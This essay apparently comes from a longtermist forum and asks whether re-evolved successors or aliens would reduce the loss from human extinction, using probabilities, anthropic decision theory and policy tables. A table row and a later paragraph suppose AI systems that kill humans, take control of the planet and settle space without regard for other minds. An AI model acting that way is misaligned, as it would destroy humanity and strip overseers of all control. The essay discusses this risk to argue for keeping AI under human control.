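Big Think uses a flightless bird, the Aldabra rail, to illustrate how evolution can repeat itself. Rails from Madagascar flew to the island of Aldabra, found no predators and lost the ability to fly. A flood later covered the island and wiped them out. After the sea fell, more rails arrived from Madagascar, and their descendants became flightless too.

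The second origin was possible because the ancestral species was still alive nearby. Losing flight is also a much smaller change than developing technology. Chimpanzees are our closest living relatives, but they are not our ancestors, and our two lineages have evolved separately for about 6 million years.

The same article contains two different judgements about q. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, says in an interview that re-evolution offers a safety net, but "a much smaller chance than people imagine". The article itself calls the return of intelligence within 500 million years an "overwhelmingly safe bet". Neither judgement comes with a number. Even if the safe bet meant 95 percent, a twentieth of the loss would remain, and the loss is so large that most people would not ignore that fraction.

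### The cause of extinction

A single value of q can't cover every way humans might die out. A pandemic that killed only humans would spare chimpanzees, elephants and crows, and might even give them more room. An asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs would do far more damage. That impact killed nearly all land animals heavier than about 25 kilograms, and an adult chimpanzee weighs more than that.

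| Cause of human extinction | What is left | Effect on a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic confined to humans | Apes and nearly all other animals | The best chance, and possibly the shortest wait |
| Large asteroid impact | Small land animals and much sea life | A longer wait, with more steps to repeat |
| AI systems that kill humans and remain | Machines in control of the planet | Evolution may get no second chance, so the value of the machines' future decides |

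These differences can change priorities. Suppose a fatal pandemic is ten times as likely as a fatal asteroid impact, but the chance that no successor follows is 30 percent after the pandemic and 90 percent after the impact. The pandemic is then only about three times as likely to end technological life on Earth for good.

*Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) considers what would have happened if radiation from an exploding star had struck Earth while our ancestors were vulnerable to it. After past mass extinctions, life diversified again within tens of millions of years, and the paper estimates that even a severe loss would set evolution back by at most about 100 million years. It makes no definite prediction about whether advanced intelligence would return. A rapid recovery in the number of species makes an intelligent successor possible, but the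 dinosaurs' ancestors also diversified after a mass extinction, and their descendants lived for well over 100 million years without developing technology.

Even a delay that is short by evolutionary standards reduces the number of galaxies a civilization can reach, because the expansion of the universe is carrying them away. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* calculates that a civilization starting 10 billion years from now could reach only 15 percent of the volume that we can, a loss of about 2 percent for every 100 million years. If the value of a future depends on how much space a civilization can settle, a successor that took 100 million years to evolve would have a w of at most about 0.98, even if its values were identical to ours.

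On that assumption, qw can reach 0.999 only if the successor is ready within about 5 million years, which is less time than has passed since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Cutting the loss a thousandfold would therefore require a successor that is guaranteed to appear and does so very quickly.

### What a successor's future would be worth

Whether w is close to 1 is mainly an ethical question. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves argues that replacing humanity with another species or artificial intelligence need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successor is also intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain). On this view, being human has no special value in itself.

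Intelligent and sentient successors would not necessarily all have equally good futures. Humans are intelligent and sentient, yet human societies have differed enormously in how well they treated people and animals. A successor could be cruel or wipe itself out sooner than we would have.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a more detailed case in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They judge outcomes by the preferences we would have after long and careful reflection. Those preferences probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share them than an alien species or one that evolved from other animals. Advanced civilizations will have powerful tools for getting what they want, so a difference in values could have large effects.

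Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the prospect of successors matters most to people who are pessimistic about our future. Suppose Ana expects humanity's spread through space to do more harm than good, and values it at −100 and a successor's spread at −150. With no successor, extinction would avoid 100 units of harm by her estimate. If a successor is 90 percent likely, extinction has an expected value of −135, which is worse than −100, so Ana should want humans to survive. In the formula, V is negative and qw is 1.35, which reverses the sign of the loss.

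Chris, an optimist, values our future at +100. If he values a successor's future at +50 and thinks a successor is 90 percent likely, his expected loss from extinction is 55 instead of 100. If he values the successor's future at −50 because he thinks it would do harm, his expected loss is 145. The replacement argument therefore works in its usual form only for people who think both futures would be good.

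Ana might also want humans to survive so that wiser descendants could decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option has only modest value. People with good enough values to hold back for moral reasons would probably have settled space in a fairly good way. Indifferent or malicious rulers would do most of the harm, and they wouldn't use the option.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's judgement that human survival is good on balance has weak points. People who give extra weight to suffering can reject it even if happy lives will greatly outnumber miserable ones, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the most suffering-focused views could lead to a different answer. Humans might also take wild animals to other planets, or build sentient machines as tools without caring how they feel. Comparing humans with their possible successors supports the judgement only if the successors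 would do worse, and nobody has observed a successor.

Kruus raises a broader doubt about whether we can predict the value of the distant future. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts became little better than chance after about five years, whereas arguments about extinction depend on lives being good on average for 100 million to 10 billion years. Kruus finds that, under complete ignorance, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. The same ignorance would apply to successors. Someone who can't tell whether V is positive has no way to estimate w, so they can't use the replacement argument to decide what to do.

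### Successors from other stars

Aliens could replace us even if nothing on Earth did, but they would have to arise within reach and spread far enough to use the galaxies our descendants would have used. A high q for successors on Earth does not guarantee this, because life might be extremely rare even if intelligence develops easily once animals exist.

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates how much of the space our descendants could settle would otherwise go to aliens. Using its SIA-based estimate of how common spacefaring civilizations are, it simulates their spread at 80 percent of the speed of light. In the simulation, our descendants on average arrive first in only 5 percent of the space they can reach. If we never left Earth, aliens would eventually take 64 percent of the space we would have reached first, and the other 36 percent would stay empty.

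Let v be the value of our settling a given volume of space, a the value of aliens settling it, and r the fraction that they would otherwise take. The value of surviving to settle it is then proportional to v − ra. With r at 0.64, the results are:

| Value of aliens settling the space | Value of preventing human extinction, compared with a universe without aliens |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Half as good as ours | 68% |
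| As good as ours | 36% |
| As harmful as ours is good | 164% |

The value of improving our own future doesn't change, because each unit of space we settle well is worth v whatever would have happened without us. Under other assumptions, the simulation gives values of r from about 0.5 to 0.8, so between 20 and 50 percent of the loss remains even if aliens are as good as we are. For a pessimist like Ana, human settlement becomes the lesser evil once alien settlement is more than 1.56 times as bad as ours. The post gives 1.4, but its formula implies 1.56.

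Maxime Riché's 2025 forum post *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* goes further. Its cautious estimate of the share recovered is 64 percent, from the simulation just described, and its best guess is 84 percent, from the Center on Long-Term Risk's model of grabby aliens. With 84 percent recovered, 16 percent of the loss would remain if aliens used the resources as well as we would, and about 24 percent if they used them only 90 percent as well.

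Riché's estimate omits successors on Earth. Suppose such a successor is 90 percent likely, aliens would recover 84 percent of whatever it didn't use, and both are as good as we are. If these estimates are independent, only 1.6 percent of the loss remains. But they probably aren't, because both depend on how easily intelligence evolves. In the extreme case, there is a 90 percent chance that intelligence evolves easily and both Earth and other planets produce plenty of successors, and a 10 percent chance that there are no successors anywhere. A tenth of the loss then remains, however many kinds of successor we list.

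A high estimate also raises the possibility that a late Great Filter threatens us and our successors. If civilizations often arise but we see none, such a filter may stop nearly all of them, as in Grace's argument.

Riché's estimates of 64 and 84 percent both assume that we count the effects of our exact copies' choices as well as our own. In a large enough universe, such copies exist elsewhere and will make the same choices as we do. If we count only what we ourselves cause, Riché finds it mostly false that others would recover most of our resources.

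### Acting as if observers were common

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) explains why copies of a person can affect a choice without affecting what anyone believes. A machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

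Suppose the coupon costs 60 pence. You don't know how the coin landed, but if you have a copy, your copy will reason exactly as you do and make the same choice. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains, weighs a loss of 60 pence after heads against two gains of 40 pence after tails:

1/2 × (−£0.60) + 1/2 × (2 × £0.40) = +£0.10

A total utilitarian therefore buys the coupon. An average utilitarian, who cares about the average gain per person, counts only 40 pence after tails:

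1/2 × (−£0.60) + 1/2 × £0.40 = −£0.10

An average utilitarian therefore refuses. A total utilitarian buys at any price below two-thirds of a pound, but an average utilitarian buys only below half a pound.

The total utilitarian bets exactly like someone who accepts SIA, which gives tails a probability of 2/3. The average utilitarian bets like someone who accepts SSA, which gives tails a probability of 1/2. But both used a probability of 1/2 for the coin, and neither needed a view on how likely tails is given that they exist, so their bets differ only because they value different things.

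The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose a total utilitarian thinks intelligence is equally likely to be common or rare, and that a hundred times as many civilizations would be making the same decision if it is common. They should then give the common case a hundred times as much weight when choosing a policy. They can still put the chance that intelligence is common at 50 percent, and should say so if a scientist asks.

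This changes the value of preventing extinction. Suppose other civilizations would recover 90 percent of the loss if intelligence is common, and none of it if intelligence is rare. If you count only your own civilization, the share of the loss that remains is the average of 10 and 100 percent, or 55 percent. If you count all the civilizations that make the same decision, it is:

(100 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / (100 + 1) = 11%

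A rule about decisions has produced a fivefold difference in priorities without any new evidence about aliens. Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* applies Armstrong's theory to the absence of visible aliens and concludes that we should act roughly as if Earth were "pretty rare but not extremely rare".

Anthropic decision theory doesn't exactly match SIA, even for a total utilitarian. A comment on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* compares a theory on which only Earth has life, and was certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50 percent chance of life. SIA favours the Earth-only theory by 2 to 1, because that theory makes life on this particular planet twice as likely. A total utilitarian using anthropic decision theory gives far more weight to the theory with many inhabited planets, because it contains more agents who reason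 as we do, even if their histories differ from ours.

Using the theory for strategy requires adding up value across all civilizations and treating distant decisions as linked to your own. For people who are not identical, it also requires an agreed way of dividing the gains from acting together. Armstrong doesn't claim that this is the ideal theory of decision. Average utilitarians can reach different conclusions, and so can people who consider only the direct effects of their actions. Under any version of the theory, a policy of acting as if successors were common is not evidence that a successor will come.

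### Three policies compared

Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of going extinct, V is 10,000 units, and a successor's future would be as good as ours. Each of the following policies makes a one-point difference:

- The first cuts the chance of extinction from 10 to 9 percent.
- Another makes humanity's future 1 percent better if we survive, for example through wiser institutions.
- A policy of protecting other species' prospects raises q by one percentage point, for example by preserving apes and their habitats.

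| Policy | Gain if q = 0.1 | Gain if q = 0.9 | Gain if q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| Improve how the future goes | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Protect other species' prospects | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A high q strengthens the case for improving the future relative to preventing extinction. At a q of 0.9, improving the future is the better choice unless a one-point gain costs more than nine times as much as a one-point reduction in extinction risk. Nobody knows the costs, and they could easily differ by that much. If w is 0.5 instead of 1, the gain from reducing extinction risk at a q of 0.9 rises from 10 to 55, while the gain from protecting other species halves.

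The case for improving the future doesn't depend on successors. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues for this work on grounds of scale, neglectedness and tractability, and presents it as complementary to avoiding catastrophes such as human extinction. Ord's remark about the safety net supports the same conclusion as the table's left-hand column, that if re-evolution is less likely than people imagine, preventing extinction keeps most of its value. The two positions are compatible because a low q leaves both kinds of work valuable.

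The table also understates the value of reducing extinction risk, because many measures that prevent extinction also prevent smaller disasters. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry that survivors might rebuild with worse values or race recklessly towards dangerous technologies. They roughly estimate that avoiding such setbacks raises the long-term value of work on extinction risks other than AI by half.

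A successor would not replace the value of preventing smaller catastrophes, because humans would still be in charge after them. If preventing extinction is worth 1 and preventing smaller catastrophes is worth 0.5, a qw of 0.9 cuts the total from 1.5 to 0.6. The work then keeps 40 percent of its value, instead of the 10 percent it would keep if it only prevented extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that reducing extinction risk often promotes peace and international coordination, which are useful whatever future we get.

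Protecting other species so that one might succeed us helps only if humans die out. It matters more as our own risk of extinction rises, and is almost no use if some later step, such as language, makes a successor extremely unlikely. But preserving apes and elephants also benefits the animals themselves, so the case for it doesn't depend on what their descendants might achieve. Ord thinks the extinction of all life on Earth would be "a lot worse" than that of humans alone, partly because no successor could then evolve. Preventing catastrophes that would end all life stays valuable however high q is after a pandemic.

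AI needs separate treatment because it could remove both humans and their successors. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that an AI with aims unrelated to ours would probably settle space, and might create many digital minds without caring about their welfare. Suppose the AI's future had no value, and aliens as good as we are would otherwise have taken 64 percent of our space. Ordinary extinction would then lose 36 percent of V, while an AI that kept the aliens out would lose all of it. A high chance of alien successors would therefore make the AI catastrophe nearly three times as bad as ordinary extinction. Work to keep advanced AI under human control or give it good values reduces that risk and also improves the future if we survive.

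Several choices therefore make sense whether q is low or high, including making AI safe, preventing disasters that would destroy most complex life, and reducing risks that could kill hundreds of millions of people even if humanity survived. Improving institutions and values also makes sense at any q, for anyone who believes we can predict the long-term effects at all. A high but uncertain q is a reason to move some money from preventing the extinction of humans alone to these goals, particularly when the costs are similar.

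The claim that intelligence is bound to return could justify giving up on preventing human-only extinction only if a successor were nearly certain to evolve, would arrive within a few million years (if space is what counts), and would use the future almost exactly as well as we would. Even then, the plan would have to treat the deaths of everyone alive as a minor harm.
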